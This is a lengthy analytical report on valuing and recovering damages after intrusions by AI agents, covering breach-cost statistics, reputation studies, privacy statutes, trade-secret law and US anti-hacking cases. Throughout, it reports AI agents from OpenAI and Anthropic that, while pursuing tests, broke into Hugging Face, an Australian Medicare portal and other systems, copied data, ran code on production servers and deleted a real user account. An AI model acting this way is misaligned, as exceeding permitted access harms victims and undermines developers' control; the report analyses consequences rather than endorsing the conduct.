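Much of the cost of a breach doesn't depend on the number of records exposed, so multiplying the average cost per record in past breaches by the number of records in a new case can give the wrong figure. Suppose every breach costs $500,000 to investigate plus $5 per record. A breach of 5,000 records then costs $525,000, or $105 per record. Applying that rate to the example firm's 200,000 records gives $21 million, when the true cost is $1.5 million.

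The data analyst Jay Jacobs tested the shortcut on Ponemon's own published breaches in *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach* (2014). A flat rate per record fitted them badly. A curve did much better:

ln(cost) = 7.68 + 0.76 × ln(records)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula gives a cost of about $2,165 multiplied by the number of records to the power 0.76. Because that power is less than one, the cost per record falls as the breach grows, so no single cost per record applies to all breaches. Doubling the number of records raises the total cost by about 69%. The formula gives $2.4 million for a breach of 10,000 records, or $237 per record, and $13.7 million for a breach of 100,000, or $137 per record.

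The curve corrects the shape of the relationship but otherwise still relies on Ponemon's data, including the estimates of lost business. It also shouldn't be applied to breaches larger than those in Jacobs's data. Insurance claims give much lower figures. Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* found an average of 58 cents per record across 191 claims, at a time when Ponemon's average for American companies was $201. Verizon included some enormous breaches, which add millions of records to the denominator but comparatively little to the total cost. Verizon's researchers also rejected the 58-cent rate as a predictor and fitted their own curve, which predicts about $475,000 for 100,000 records and $1.26 million for a million.

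More recent insurance claims suggest that even a curve based on the number of records may not predict cost well. NetDiligence found that the number of records correlates poorly with total cost. At companies with less than $2 billion in revenue, incidents cost about $300,000 on average whether or not they exposed records. IBM warns readers not to use its cost per record for breaches involving millions of records.

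The flat rate fits agent intrusions especially poorly. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure after an agent broke in and opened five customer datasets. A price based on records would have left out nearly all the cost of that work.

### Lost reputation

None of these methods measures reputational damage well. If customers trust a company less after a break-in, it may lose sales for years, and it has no invoices to document that loss. For listed companies, researchers use event studies, which compare the company's return in the days around the announcement of the break-in with the return expected from the market's movement. They treat the difference as investors' estimate of the damage.

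Kamiya, Kang and colleagues applied the method in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2021). Shares fell by roughly 1% over three days when attackers had taken customers' financial information, but showed no clear fall when they hadn't. For a company worth $10 billion, a 1% fall is $100 million. The loss in market value was much larger than the direct costs of the attacks, and the researchers attributed much of the difference to damaged reputation.

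How the news comes out seems to matter too. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found that share prices fell about 0.7% over the month when companies disclosed an attack themselves, and about 3.6% when they withheld it and others uncovered it. Some of that gap must be due to companies hiding their worst attacks. The finding should still interest victims of agent intrusions, who may first hear of the break-in from a developer and then have to decide whether to announce it.

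*Do data breaches damage reputation?* (Makridis, 2021) measures reputation by estimated brand value instead of share price. In a sample of 45 companies, only the largest and most prominent breaches were associated with a decline, which ranged from 5% to 9%. On this evidence, an ordinary break-in with no financial data taken does little lasting harm to a company's reputation, and a victim claiming otherwise will need its own customer records to show it.

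The break-in at Hugging Face is the one agent intrusion whose damage people might try to estimate from the company's price. In late August, about six weeks after the break-in, Business Insider reported that the company was exploring a sale at about $13 billion. That was nearly triple its 2023 valuation of $4.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face explores a sale at a $13bn valuation*. Hugging Face had turned down an investment from Nvidia in 2025 that would have valued it at $7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion, which confirmed that the reported price was realistic, though the sale is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

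The sale is decent evidence that the break-in didn't ruin the company, since a buyer who knew about it, and could presumably ask for details, still agreed to pay a great deal. It doesn't show that the break-in cost Hugging Face nothing, or that the publicity helped. An event study compares share prices a few days apart, so little else has time to affect them. Here the gap is about a year, and other things could have raised the price. According to The Next Web, market interest in companies that supply AI infrastructure had grown. A portfolio manager also told Axios that Nvidia, the buyer, wanted to protect its chip sales (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026)).

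The company's value rose 85%, from $7 billion to $12.93 billion. If the break-in had lowered the later figure by 1%, the rise without it would have been 87%, and nobody can forecast an AI company's value a year ahead to within two percentage points.

### The example firm, priced by each method

The table shows the estimated cost of the same intrusion based on each source. The share-price row assumes that the firm is listed and worth $500 million, five times its revenue, and that the agent took financial information.

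| Method | Working | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own ledger | Itemised costs | $1.76 million |
| NetDiligence, hacking claims | Average, revenue under $2 billion | $135,000 |
| NetDiligence, similar revenue | Average, $50 million to $300 million | $374,000 |
| NetDiligence, technology companies | Average, revenue under $2 billion | $876,000 |
| Romanosky | 0.4% of $100 million | $400,000 |
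| Cyentia | Median incident | almost $3 million |
| IBM, worldwide | Average | $4.99 million |
| Baker Donelson, IBM's US figure | Average | $11.5 million |
| Verizon's 2015 rate | 200,000 × $0.58 | $116,000 |
| Ponemon's 2014 rate | 200,000 × $201 | $40.2 million |
| Jacobs's curve | $2,165 × 200,000^0.76 | $23 million |
| Share price | 1% of $500 million | $5 million |

The highest price is almost 350 times the lowest, and both come from methods that use a flat cost per record. Without the per-record methods, the range is still wide, but most of the remaining differences have explanations. IBM's averages probably describe bigger companies. The share-price figure already includes the repair bill, so adding it to the firm's ledger would count that bill twice. If the agent took no financial information, Kamiya and colleagues' results suggest the share-price figure should be close to zero.

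The best matches are the average claims for hacking, for companies with similar revenue and for technology companies, and all three are well below the ledger's total. In NetDiligence's data, only about 4% of claims from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $1 million. Those companies had an average revenue of $108 million, almost the same as the example firm's. The ledger therefore either describes an unusually bad break-in or has some entries that are too high.

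Comparing the ledger with claims data line by line helps show where they differ. Staff time accounts for $600,000 of the ledger, and insurers often don't pay for salaried staff, so much of it may be missing from claims data. Without staff time, the total is still $1.16 million. Outside forensics costs $500,000 in the ledger, about six times the $83,000 average for claims from companies of similar size, so a developer's lawyer would be right to ask about that invoice first. Legal work and notices cost $200,000, while the average bills for legal guidance and notification add up to about $67,000.

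The firm may be able to justify the difference. Its clean-up took 4,000 hours, far more than a stolen email password would require, and having to reconstruct thousands of agent actions could plausibly multiply the forensics bill by six. But the firm has to show this from its own invoices and timesheets, because an average can't prove or disprove what one victim lost. The average can only show which entries need the most support.

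The right source depends on what the figure is for. A victim seeking compensation should rely on its own ledger and use claims of the same size and cause to find weak entries. An insurer that wants to know what a typical claim will cost needs a median from claims data, adjusted for the company's revenue. To set a premium, it needs the mean and a good estimate of the largest losses, so it should fit a loss distribution. Public databases are useful for studying incidents too large for any policy to cover in full, but the incidents in them are not a representative sample. Event studies suit listed companies that have lost sensitive data. IBM's report provides a thorough checklist of costs that a victim might forget, but its headline average should not be used in a damages claim from a firm with $100 million in revenue.

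### Intruders who don't want money

Nearly all of these studies describe break-ins by people, most of whom wanted money. The agents in the known cases were trying to finish a test. They didn't demand a ransom, and there is no sign that they tried to sell what they took.

Ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's systems and demand money to restore them, accounts for 69% of the total cost at companies below $2 billion in revenue in NetDiligence's data. Removing those claims cuts the average from $264,000 to about $116,000. The ransom is only part of the cost of these attacks. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes business interruption as commonly the largest component of a claim, but intruders who aren't trying to stop the business usually don't cause it. Only 316 of the 8,936 claims from these smaller companies reported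 any business interruption, and ransomware caused 81% of those.

IBM's figures on AI are no better suited to the purpose. Baker Donelson reports that AI-driven attacks added about $1 million to the cost of a breach, but 45% of those attacks were deepfake impersonations, and most of the rest were AI-written malware and phishing. The added cost reflects what criminals do with AI tools, so it should not be added to the price of an agent intrusion.

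An agent intrusion is closer to a mixture of two categories in the claims data, hacking and system glitches, because it uses a hacker's techniques but has no motive, like a software fault. For companies with less than $2 billion in revenue, NetDiligence's average is $135,000 for hacking and $182,000 for system glitches, although the glitch average is based on only 18 claims. The two figures are reassuringly close. For a typical agent intrusion at a small or medium company, $100,000 to $400,000 seems a reasonable first guess, with the upper end for a firm the size of the example firm.

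That guess could be too low because the victim has to respond as if a criminal had got in, and an agent can leave more behind for investigators to read. Slow discovery also adds to the cost, whoever the intruder is. Breaches that took more than 200 days to find and contain cost an average of $5.65 million in IBM's 2026 data, compared with $4.32 million for quicker ones, according to Baker Donelson. Anthropic didn't find its January case until September.

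There is also very little data to check the guess against. Claims Journal says that insurers have relatively few past claims for losses caused by AI, and that the summer's agent incidents caused no reported damage. Hugging Face's rebuilding certainly cost money, so "no reported damage" is best read as meaning that no one published a cost figure.

The averages are least trustworthy for the largest losses. Excluding ransomware removes the worst cases from the data: among companies with less than $2 billion in revenue, the largest ransomware claim was $108 million, while the largest hacking claim was $22 million. Yet an agent could cause an outage as large as a ransomware attack does without seeking a ransom, by deleting or encrypting the wrong database while pursuing another goal. At Hugging Face the agent simulated destructive commands instead of running them, but one of Anthropic's agents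 deleted a real user account. The victim of such an outage could at least call the agent's developer, which might shorten it. Data on human attackers cannot establish how often agents will cause these outages.

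## Valuing exposed personal data and copied secrets

The example firm's $1.76 million ledger includes no amount for the exposed records of 200,000 people or for any code the agent copied, because neither loss produces an invoice. The firm still has its code and its database, and most of the people in the database will never notice the exposure. Under some legal rules, though, the value assigned to the exposed records would be many times the repair bill.

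### Four measures of harm to a person

The narrowest measure is the money people can prove they lost. If 200 of the 200,000 people in the database each lose $500 to fraud, the total is $100,000, or 50 cents per person in the database. After an agent intrusion, the provable loss is probably close to zero, since the agents in the known cases weren't trying to get money. Fraud could still follow if an agent left a copy of the data where a criminal could find it.

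Another measure is the cost of protecting the people affected, usually with credit monitoring, which warns them when someone opens an account in their name. Providers often charge only for people who sign up, and most don't. If 5% of the 200,000 accept a year of monitoring at $60, the firm pays $600,000. The expense is sensible if the agent copied Social Security numbers, but monitoring does very little for someone whose email address leaked.

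Some statutes set damages per person, so claimants don't have to prove a loss. Another measure is the settlement in similar cases divided by the number of people affected. Capital One, an American bank, paid $190 million over a 2019 breach that affected about 98 million Americans, or $1.94 each. T-Mobile's $350 million settlement over a 2021 breach comes to about $4.50 each, and Yahoo's $117.5 million to about 60 cents. These averages include the many people who never filed a claim. At $2 per person, the example firm would pay $400,000. That may be a bit low for a small case, since legal and administrative costs don't shrink in proportion to the number of people.

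### California's statutory range

The best-known American statute of this kind is California's Consumer Privacy Act. Under *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.150*, people whose data is exposed by a business's failure to maintain reasonable security can recover a set amount per incident, or their actual damages if those are greater. The set amount was originally between $100 and $750 and is now between $107 and $799, according to Cole and Ocampo's *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (2025). The state's privacy agency adjusts it for inflation every two years, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024), so the next change is due in January 2027.

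For 200,000 people, the total would be $20 million to $150 million under the original range and $21.4 million to $159.8 million under the current one. The top figure is more than the example firm earns in a year. But these totals would apply only if everyone in the database qualified, which is very unlikely.

Only California residents count as consumers under the act, according to Usercentrics, a privacy software company. About 12% of Americans live in California. If the same share of the firm's users live there, 24,000 of them could claim, and the range falls to between $2.6 million and $19.2 million.

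The text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) also covers only certain categories of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or an email address together with its password, and only if the business had neither encrypted nor redacted the data. One of Anthropic's agents downloaded every user's email address from a company whose systems it entered. Email addresses alone don't qualify, so those would probably support no damages under this section.

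Finally, the claimants have to show that the business failed in its duty to maintain reasonable security. If an agent gets into a company that was reasonably secure, the statutory sum is zero. If the claimants succeed, the judge chooses an amount within the range based on factors such as the nature and seriousness of the misconduct, according to the copy of the section published by Proteus Cyber.

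### Suing over risk alone

A person whose records an agent copied may be unable to claim damages in American federal courts if no harm has followed. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 sue for damages over the reports. It turned away the other 6,332, whose files had not been sent to other businesses, because a risk of future harm that never came about isn't a concrete injury.

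A copied database makes a somewhat stronger case than an unsent letter, because the data reached someone who had no right to it. Lower courts have let some breach victims sue on that basis. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), a federal appeals court allowed a claim by a former employee whose Social Security number hackers had taken, partly because the hackers had deliberately targeted the data. Victims of an agent intrusion would have trouble showing this if the agent copied their records while looking for something else. They may do better in state courts, which the federal limit doesn't bind.

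European law is more generous on paper. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people compensation for non-material damage, which includes distress. The EU's Court of Justice has worked out what that means in a series of rulings:

- In *Österreichische Post* (2023), it held that a breach of the GDPR isn't enough by itself and that the claimant must show some damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.
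- In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which followed the theft of millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. It also held that the organisation holding the data has to prove its security was appropriate.
- In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back within half an hour, apparently unread. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't damage.

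In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which strangers had collected Facebook users' details and published them online, with phone numbers linked to names. The court held that losing control of one's data is itself damage, even without misuse or any particular distress, and suggested about €100 as appropriate compensation.

At €100 each, damages for 200,000 people come to €20 million. That figure does not carry over directly to an agent intrusion, because anyone could download the Facebook data from the open internet. A copy that exists only in a developer's logs is closer to the shop's paperwork. If only a language model processed the data and the developer then deleted the logs, a court would have to decide whether that counts as someone having read it. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

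### From $400,000 to $160 million

These results for the example firm are alternative prices for the same exposure, so adding them would be wrong.

| Measure | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Proven financial loss | 200 people × $500 | $100,000 |
| Settlement | 200,000 × $2 | $400,000 |
| Credit monitoring | 10,000 people × $60 | $600,000 |
| California's range, residents only | 24,000 × $107 to $799 | $2.6 million to $19.2 million |
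| German figure | 200,000 × €100 | €20 million |
| California's range, everyone | 200,000 × $107 to $799 | $21.4 million to $159.8 million |

Most of the spread comes from how many people can and do claim, and how likely they are to win. California's statutory minimum is $107. If 12% of the people in a database are Californians and their claim has a 15% chance of success, the expected payment is $107 × 0.12 × 0.15, or about $1.93 for each person in the database. If everyone affected lived in Germany but only 2% claimed their €100, the average would be €2 per person. The 15% and the 2% are guesses, but they show how a $2 settlement can be consistent with a $107 minimum.

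A negotiator would therefore start from comparable settlements, which for this firm means roughly $400,000 to $1 million, or $2 to $5 per person. They would then adjust for how many of those affected are Californians, how sensitive the data is and how good the firm's security was. The users' lawyers will mention the $159.8 million, and the firm can't entirely ignore it, since even the Californians' share could cost more than ten times the ledger's total. But both sides know that a firm of this size couldn't pay the maximum.

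This figure covers only what the firm may owe its users. Recovering that money from the developer is harder, because both the California act and the GDPR mainly target the organisation that held the data. If the firm's security was reasonable, the Californians' claim fails and leaves nothing to recover. If its security was poor, the firm has to pay, but the developer can argue that the firm's negligence caused the exposure. The firm should claim what it actually paid its users, plus the cost of dealing with them, and expect a dispute over its share of the blame. Until someone makes a claim, the $400,000 should be listed separately from the $1.76 million, as a possible liability.

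### What the Product Liability Directive adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives individuals a more direct way to claim compensation from the developer. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer refuses a court's order to hand over evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. That presumption could be the directive's most important provision for an injured person who has no access to an agent's logs.

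The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work, but not the copying of data. One of Anthropic's agents deleted a real user's account. If a product covered by the directive deleted someone's family photos, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them. If it only copied the photos, the owner would have to rely on the GDPR, because a loss of privacy doesn't in itself count as damage under the directive.

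Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the example firm couldn't use it to recover its response costs, its lost profit or the value of its code. Even individuals probably couldn't claim for harm caused by a model still in internal testing, because the directive covers products that a manufacturer has put on the market or into service. Most of the known intrusions happened during tests, so the directive might not have helped even if it had been in force last summer.

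### Three prices for copied code

Companies usually value stolen code by what it cost to develop, the market value it has lost, or the fee a willing buyer would have paid to use it. Suppose the example firm spent $10 million writing its product. Keeping the code secret earns the firm an extra $1 million a year and should for another five years, which is worth about $4 million today at 8% interest.

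The code cost $10 million to develop, but that is nearly always the wrong measure of the loss because the firm still has the code. It would be a fair measure if the agent had destroyed the only copy. The lost market value is $4 million if the code reaches the firm's competitors and close to nothing if it doesn't. If there is a 2% chance that it reaches them, the expected loss is $80,000. The licence fee depends on how the code would be used. A competitor might pay millions to build a product on it, while someone who wanted to look at it for an afternoon might pay $20,000.

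The prosecution of Kevin Mitnick shows how valuing copied code at its development cost can produce large, disputed claims. Mitnick was an American hacker who copied source code from phone makers and software companies in the early 1990s, and nobody showed that he sold any of it. The companies told the FBI that they had lost nearly $300 million. Sun Microsystems alone claimed $80 million, based on the cost of developing its Solaris operating system. Mitnick's supporters replied that the companies hadn't reported any such losses to their shareholders, and that Sun was by then offering the Solaris code to students and teachers for about $100.

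In August 1999, a federal judge ordered Mitnick to pay $4,125. The claimed losses were about 70,000 times as much. Prosecutors had asked for $1.5 million, but the judge set the lower sum largely according to what Mitnick could be expected to earn after prison. Because the sum had little to do with the value of the code, the gap is weaker evidence that the companies made up their figures than people often claim. The companies' silence towards shareholders is better evidence, since a real loss of $80 million would have been hard to leave out of the accounts.

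American courts disagree about when the owner of a trade secret can recover the development costs that the taker avoided, so damages for an agent intrusion could depend on which court hears the case. Federal trade secret law lets an owner recover its own loss and any further gain to the taker, or a reasonable royalty instead. That gain can include avoided development costs. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the appeals court in New York threw out a jury award of about $285 million for such costs to a maker of health insurance software, because the company still had its secrets and they had kept their value. The appeals court in Chicago had been more generous to the owner in *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), a case under state law. It upheld $140 million for the benefit Tata gained from copied documents, although nobody had shown that Tata built them into a product.

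### A copy made to finish a task

Even in Chicago, the victim would have to identify some benefit to the developer, and an agent that copies files to finish a task may not have produced any. If the agents found answers to their hacking test in Hugging Face's datasets, they spoiled OpenAI's test. OpenAI avoided no development costs as a result, and it is hard to see what licence fee it would have agreed to pay for answers that spoiled its own test.

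That leaves the owner's loss, which depends mostly on where the copy goes next. The agent's lack of interest in selling the code reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. The copy may remain on an outside machine that the agent used, or in logs that hundreds of the developer's employees can search. The developer might also train a later model on records of the agent's actions, which could then reproduce parts of the code for a stranger. The developer can lower the price by tracing each copy, deleting it and confirming that none went into training. If that cuts the chance of a leak from 2% to 0.2%, the example firm's expected loss falls from $80,000 to $8,000.

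Credentials need different treatment because a stolen password is worthless once its owner has cancelled it, and the ledger already includes the cost of cancelling it. A dataset for testing AI models is useful only while the models haven't seen it, so a single copy in a model's training data can destroy its value. The owner would then have to write new questions, so the development cost is roughly the right measure of the loss, unlike for most copied secrets.

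A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September, alleging that Hugging Face's servers had disclosed confidential information, including production credentials. The suit doesn't ask for money damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so the Hugging Face case may never produce a court's valuation of what the agents copied.

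### The Australian Medicare portal

An intrusion in Australia shows how these methods apply when the victim is a government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, and the government had found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal information.

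OpenAI gave more detail in its notice to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to the notice, as quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created "a small test file on the server". OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records or credentials, or deleted anything.

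On that evidence, the price of the personal data is zero. If the Medicare portal is one of the sensitive foreign health databases in the California Attorney General's complaint, the complaint's description of it doesn't match the Australian government's. Australia has about 27 million people, so even at $2 a person, a breach of everyone's records would be priced at about $54 million rather than zero.

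The copied files are probably worth very little too. Nobody sells a government portal's settings, and no competitor could use them to take business from Medicare. An attacker could have used them to plan another break-in, but fixing the weakness removes most of that risk.

The remaining cost is the work of responding. Services Australia's security staff had to check OpenAI's warning, confirm the weakness with specialist testers, repair it and investigate what the agent had done, with some analysts working overnight. Australia's signals intelligence agency then joined the forensic investigation. The government doesn't seem to have published a cost for this work, but as a hypothetical example, 20 specialists working three 40-hour weeks at $150 an hour would cost $360,000.

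OpenAI's delay may have added to the cost. It had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day. An intrusion is harder to investigate after 83 days, especially if the agency has since overwritten some of its logs.

The government also set up a taskforce to review how prepared it was for AI incidents in general. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the intrusion mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the government accepted all 18 recommendations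 in November. Most of the spending on this work is betterment, even though the intrusion prompted it. Australia would have a hard time charging OpenAI for a better crisis plan, but it would have a much better claim to the $360,000.

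## What a court will award the company that was broken into

To recover the full $1.76 million or so that it lost, the example firm has to prove its losses, show that the developer broke a particular law, and show that this law compensates for each kind of loss it claims. In the United States, two laws against hacking cover most of the firm's costs, but they require proof that the developer acted intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in. A negligence claim requires only carelessness, but it often excludes purely financial losses. No court seems to have decided any of these claims for an agent intrusion yet, so the best guides are cases about human hackers, spyware and an AI shopping assistant.

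### The federal anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. When an intruder has obtained information, the victim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Judge Smith (2026) listed these requirements in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

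The $5,000 threshold is low, since 34 hours of staff time at $150 an hour is enough to meet it. It would still exclude the chemistry teacher whose site the agents edited about 30 times. If undoing each edit takes ten minutes, the repair takes five hours and costs $750 at the same rate.

The act's definition of "loss" fits the example firm's ledger quite well. It covers any reasonable cost to the victim, including the cost of responding to the break-in, assessing the damage and restoring systems to their earlier condition. Lost revenue counts only if an interruption of service caused it. The firm can therefore claim for forensics, rebuilding, staff hours and the profit it lost while a quarter of its service was down. It probably can't claim for sales lost months later because customers no longer trusted it, or for hardening, which goes beyond restoring systems to their earlier condition.

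Under this act, a court has already rejected the argument that salaried staff cost the firm nothing extra, which a developer could raise again. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), a former employee of an internet provider deleted some of its databases, and salaried staff did much of the repair. The Ninth Circuit saw no reason why the loss should depend on whether a victim uses employees or contractors. It also approved an instruction that let the jury count measures reasonably necessary to secure the system again, which supports counting the emergency fix that lets a service return.

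A victim whose CFAA claim relies on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic damages, not punitive ones. The victim has two years to sue from the break-in or the discovery of the damage. The act also bars claims over negligently designed software, and a developer would probably argue that this covers a badly contained model.

### How *Van Buren* narrowed the act

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that this didn't violate the CFAA, because the sergeant was entitled to use the database, whatever the motive. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. The act therefore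 gives a company little help against an agent that misuses information its login was meant to reach. The ruling doesn't protect an agent that runs its own code on 41 of a stranger's production servers.

The Court also remarked that the act's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. Judges disagree about how much that excludes. In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the social network X's claim against a nonprofit that had obtained its data, because X's investigation costs weren't technological harms. Two years later, in the Amazon case, another judge of the same court counted the hours staff spent responding to an AI agent as loss.

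If the narrower reading prevails, it will hurt the victims with the least damage. One of Anthropic's agents entered a company's web application and then stopped on its own. That company might recover none of the cost of confirming that the agent had changed nothing. Hugging Face, which had to rebuild servers, would find it much easier to recover its costs.

### The intent problem

Intent is a bigger obstacle to a CFAA claim than loss. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins probably didn't violate the act, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in.

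A victim that can't prove intentional access gains nothing from the provision on reckless damage, which some lawyers see as a way around this requirement. The provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that a developer may be reckless if it tests a highly capable model's hacking skills with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. Even then, the recklessness would concern only the damage, and the access would still have to be intentional.

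Their two precedents have the same weakness, which is that both defendants meant to reach other people's systems and only the damage was unintended. Robert Morris designed a self-copying program to enter other people's computers, and after he released it in 1988, it spread through university, government and military machines. A court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent customers' cars a remote software update that allegedly damaged a system in them. But as far as anyone has shown, no one at OpenAI chose to reach Hugging Face.

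A developer would have a much weaker case if its staff had noticed the agents inside another company's systems and let them continue, so a victim's lawyers will want the developer's alerts and internal messages as much as the agents' logs.

### What *Amazon v. Perplexity* settles

Amazon's case against Perplexity is the closest thing to a ruling on an AI agent as an intruder. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, then sued in November 2025. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. On 10 September it rejected Amazon's bid to restore the order, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

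The district judge found that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, including "numerous hours" that employees put into tools to block Comet and detect its return. The judge acknowledged that *Van Buren* complicates the question, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*. The finding is generous to Amazon, since new blocking tools would count as betterment in the example firm's ledger. It is also weak support for a damages claim, because it concerned only whether Amazon had passed the $5,000 threshold. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order without deciding what "loss" includes, so it is still unsettled what counts as loss when the intruder is an agent.

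The appeal instead depended on who had "accessed" Amazon. Smith reasoned that the CFAA applies to persons and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The user's browser contacted Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did so directly, so the user accessed Amazon. Any ambiguity in the statute also favoured Perplexity, because courts read ambiguous criminal laws against liability.

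An escaped agent has no outside user in the role that Perplexity's customer played. The developer starts the agent, runs it and gives it its task, and the agent contacts the victim's servers without going through anyone else's browser. Ropes & Gray thinks the result may differ if an agent communicates directly with a third party's servers, and Smith expressly left open what would happen if a company controlled an agent so as to gain entry. A victim therefore still has a decent argument under the ruling that the developer "accessed" its systems.

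Intent is harder to prove if an agent is only a tool, because what it wrote isn't any person's knowledge. The victim still has to find someone at the developer who knew. A complaint against OpenAI, described by Bot Mutiny, cites METR's finding that some agents, in their reasoning, called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical". If those agents are only tools, their reasoning would mainly be useful as evidence of what the developer's staff could have read.

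### California's section 502

California's anti-hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, suits a victim better. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone or something else to do so. It has no $5,000 minimum, and the victim has three years to sue. The court can also make a losing defendant pay the victim's legal fees.

Compensation under the section includes what the victim reasonably and necessarily spent to check whether the intruder had altered, damaged or deleted anything. It covers checks that find nothing wrong, such as Hugging Face's checks of its public models and software packages.

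The difficulty is the word "knowingly". Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (AB 316) has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Many people had expected developers to make that argument.

Section 1714.46 takes away a defence, but the victim still has to prove its case, including that the developer knew. *When AI goes rogue*, from Independent Tribune, notes that a developer can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame. A state law on defences probably can't help with a federal claim under the CFAA. The statute should matter most in a negligence case, where it stops a developer from arguing that the agent's own choices broke the link between a careless test and the break-in.

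The complaint against OpenAI alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Federal courts define wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. According to the complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. If accurate, this is fairly strong evidence that someone at OpenAI knew agents could reach the internet, but much weaker evidence that anyone knew they would enter Hugging Face. The outcome may therefore depend on how specific the knowledge has to be.

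### *WhatsApp v. NSO*

WhatsApp's lawsuit against the Israeli spyware company NSO Group is the best guide to what a court might award. In 2019 NSO used WhatsApp's systems to send its Pegasus spyware to about 1,400 WhatsApp users. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under the CFAA and section 502, and for breach of contract. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation, the full amount requested, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case* by Davis Polk, the law firm that led WhatsApp's trial team.

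The compensation was mostly for the time staff spent investigating the attack and closing the hole. At $150 an hour, it would pay for about 2,965 hours, fewer than the 4,000 on the example firm's timesheets. The example firm, with $100 million in revenue, would therefore be claiming more than one of the world's largest messaging services did, which is another reason for it to expect close questioning about its hours. But the verdict also shows that a jury will pay for staff time in full when the victim documents it.

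The punitive award was about 376 times the compensation, and it didn't last. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times compensation or more, though it allowed for exceptions when a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss. Hamilton decided that there wasn't a sufficient basis for calling NSO's conduct "particularly egregious" and capped the ratio at nine to one, Courthouse News reported. That gives:

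9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025) reports the same figure. The total award fell from $167.7 million to about $4.4 million. According to SecurityWeek, NSO had argued for no more than $1.77 million, roughly four times the compensatory damages.

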